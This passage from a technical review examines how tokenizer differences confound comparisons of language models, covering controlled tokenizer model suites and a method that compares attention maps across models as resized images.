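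### Models that differ only in their tokenizer

The most direct control is to train models that differ only in their tokenizers. Altıntaş and colleagues released 14 such models, each with about a billion parameters outside the embeddings. The models use existing tokenizers, including those of GPT-2, Llama 3.2, multilingual BERT and ByT5, and were trained on English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. Their starting values also match, so a piece that appears in two vocabularies begins with the same vector in both models.

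Even when researchers change only the tokenizer, the models also differ in size and in how much text they train on. Lopardo and colleagues point out that the models range from 1.3 to 2.3 billion parameters, because vocabularies range from 259 entries to about 256,000 and each model stores vectors for every entry. Every model trained on about 100 billion tokens, which is about 100 gigabytes of text for the byte-level model and 471 gigabytes for the one with Gemma 2's tokenizer.

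Altıntaş and colleagues could have fixed the amount of text instead, but then the models would have trained for different numbers of steps, which the researchers consider a worse problem. As a check, they trained four models on equal amounts of text. The amount of text affected accuracy on clean questions but did not explain how well the models coped with typos and other variations. If an analyst probes the main 14 models for morphology, differences between them may therefore not come from word splitting alone.

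The tokenizers also differ in several ways at once, including vocabulary size, algorithm, training text and the treatment of spaces. TokenMonster learns its own boundaries instead of first splitting text into words, so some of its pieces may overlap two words. The analyst would have to merge those words before comparing TokenMonster with the other tokenizers.

Lopardo and colleagues also used two suites that vary the tokenizer more systematically:

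- One consists of English models with 350 million parameters that differ in how the tokenizer builds its vocabulary and divides text. Its creators released 54, of which 45 were usable.
- The other, VISTA, is new. It has models for English, Thai, Urdu, Amharic and Vietnamese with two tokenizer algorithms and up to eight vocabulary sizes, from 8,192 to 114,688 entries.

VISTA comes closest to changing one property at a time, and several of its languages are very different from English. But its models have only 130 or 350 million parameters, and a larger vocabulary still makes the model larger. In the larger English models, the embedding table grows from 17 to 201 million parameters.

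The tokenizer affected benchmark scores in all three suites. Average performance varied by 4.5 points among the models of Altıntaş and colleagues, by up to 5.0 points among the 350-million-parameter English models, and by 1.7 to 3.8 points in VISTA, depending on the language. These scores measure answers to benchmark questions, not word-level attention or hidden states. Running the parsing and probing tests from earlier sections on these models would show directly how much word-level results depend on the tokenizer.

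Replacing the tokenizer of a trained model, as Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl do, takes much less compute. They train only the input vectors of the new pieces, so both versions share all attention and feed-forward weights. But their method is partly circular for comparing attention, because it trains the new version to imitate the old one's attention output on common segments.

### Comparing attention maps as images

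A different approach avoids words altogether. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, asked whether different models produce similar attention for the same sentence. They first had to deal with models that have different numbers of layers and heads. If $A_\ell$ is the average attention matrix of layer $\ell$, they expand the product used in attention rollout:

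$$\prod_{\ell=1}^{N} (A_\ell + I) = I + \sum_{\ell} A_\ell + \sum_{\ell < m} A_m A_\ell + \dots$$

Each term collects the paths that pass through attention a given number of times and otherwise follow the residual connection. The first-order map is the average of $A_\ell$ over all layers, so every model yields one matrix per sentence, regardless of how many layers it has.

These matrices still have one row per subword piece. Liang and colleagues cut each sentence to its first 50 words, set unusually large weights to zero and rescaled the rows. They then resized every matrix to 50 × 50 as if it were an image. For causal models, they also masked the upper triangle, where resizing had created nonzero values.

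To test the similarity, they took a sentence's map from one model and searched 1,000 maps from another model for the most similar image. Random guessing would find the right sentence 0.1% of the time. Searches using first-order maps found it in 83.2% to 95.9% of cases between pairs of Qwen2-1.5B, Gemma2-2B and Llama3.2-3B. In a related test, an image classifier trained on maps from four models had to recognize the same sentences in maps from a fifth. Its accuracy fell to 1.6% or less when the four models had random parameters or shuffled layers, so the similarity depends on what the models have learned.

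Resizing lines up the words only if splits are spread evenly through the sentence. Resizing to 50 positions puts the end of word $w$ at $50c_w/n$, where $c_w$ is the number of pieces up to that point and $n$ is the total. Suppose one model's tokenizer leaves 50 words whole, and a second model's produces ten extra pieces, all in the first ten words. In the second model, word 30 ends at piece 40 of 60, which resizing moves to position 33.3. Comparing the two maps position by position therefore matches word 30 in the second model with roughly word 33 in the first. This does little harm when the goal is to recognize a sentence, but it would matter for a claim about a particular verb and its object.

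Misalignment should lower the similarity, which makes the high scores more impressive. But tokenization could also raise them. If two tokenizers split the same rare name, and both models have learned to attend strongly between the pieces of a word, both maps will have high attention weights at that position. The tests with random parameters don't rule this out, because they also remove the learned behavior. A better check would be to convert the maps to word level and exclude the diagonal before comparing them.

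The results for bidirectional models are consistent with a tokenizer effect but don't prove one. Matching sentences between BERT and Electra, which both use WordPiece tokenizers, succeeds in 91.6% of cases in one direction and 92.4% in the other. Matching either model with RoBERTa, which uses byte-level byte-pair encoding, succeeds in 51.9% to 75.9% of cases. BERT and Electra also have more similar training data, which could produce the same pattern. Gemma and Llama have quite different tokenizers but still reach 94.1% and 95.3%, perhaps because their large vocabularies leave most English words whole.

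Liang and colleagues also trained a parser on one model's attention maps and applied it to other models' maps without retraining. A parser trained on BERT-base found the right governor for 81.2% of words with BERT-base's own maps, 71.1% with Electra-base's and 58.0% with RoBERTa-base's. A parser trained on RoBERTa-base reached 78.4% with RoBERTa-base's maps, so those maps contain much of the same information, but in a form that the BERT parser cannot fully use. Repeating the transfer with the 14 models of Altıntaş and colleagues would show how much of the drop in accuracy is due to the tokenizer.
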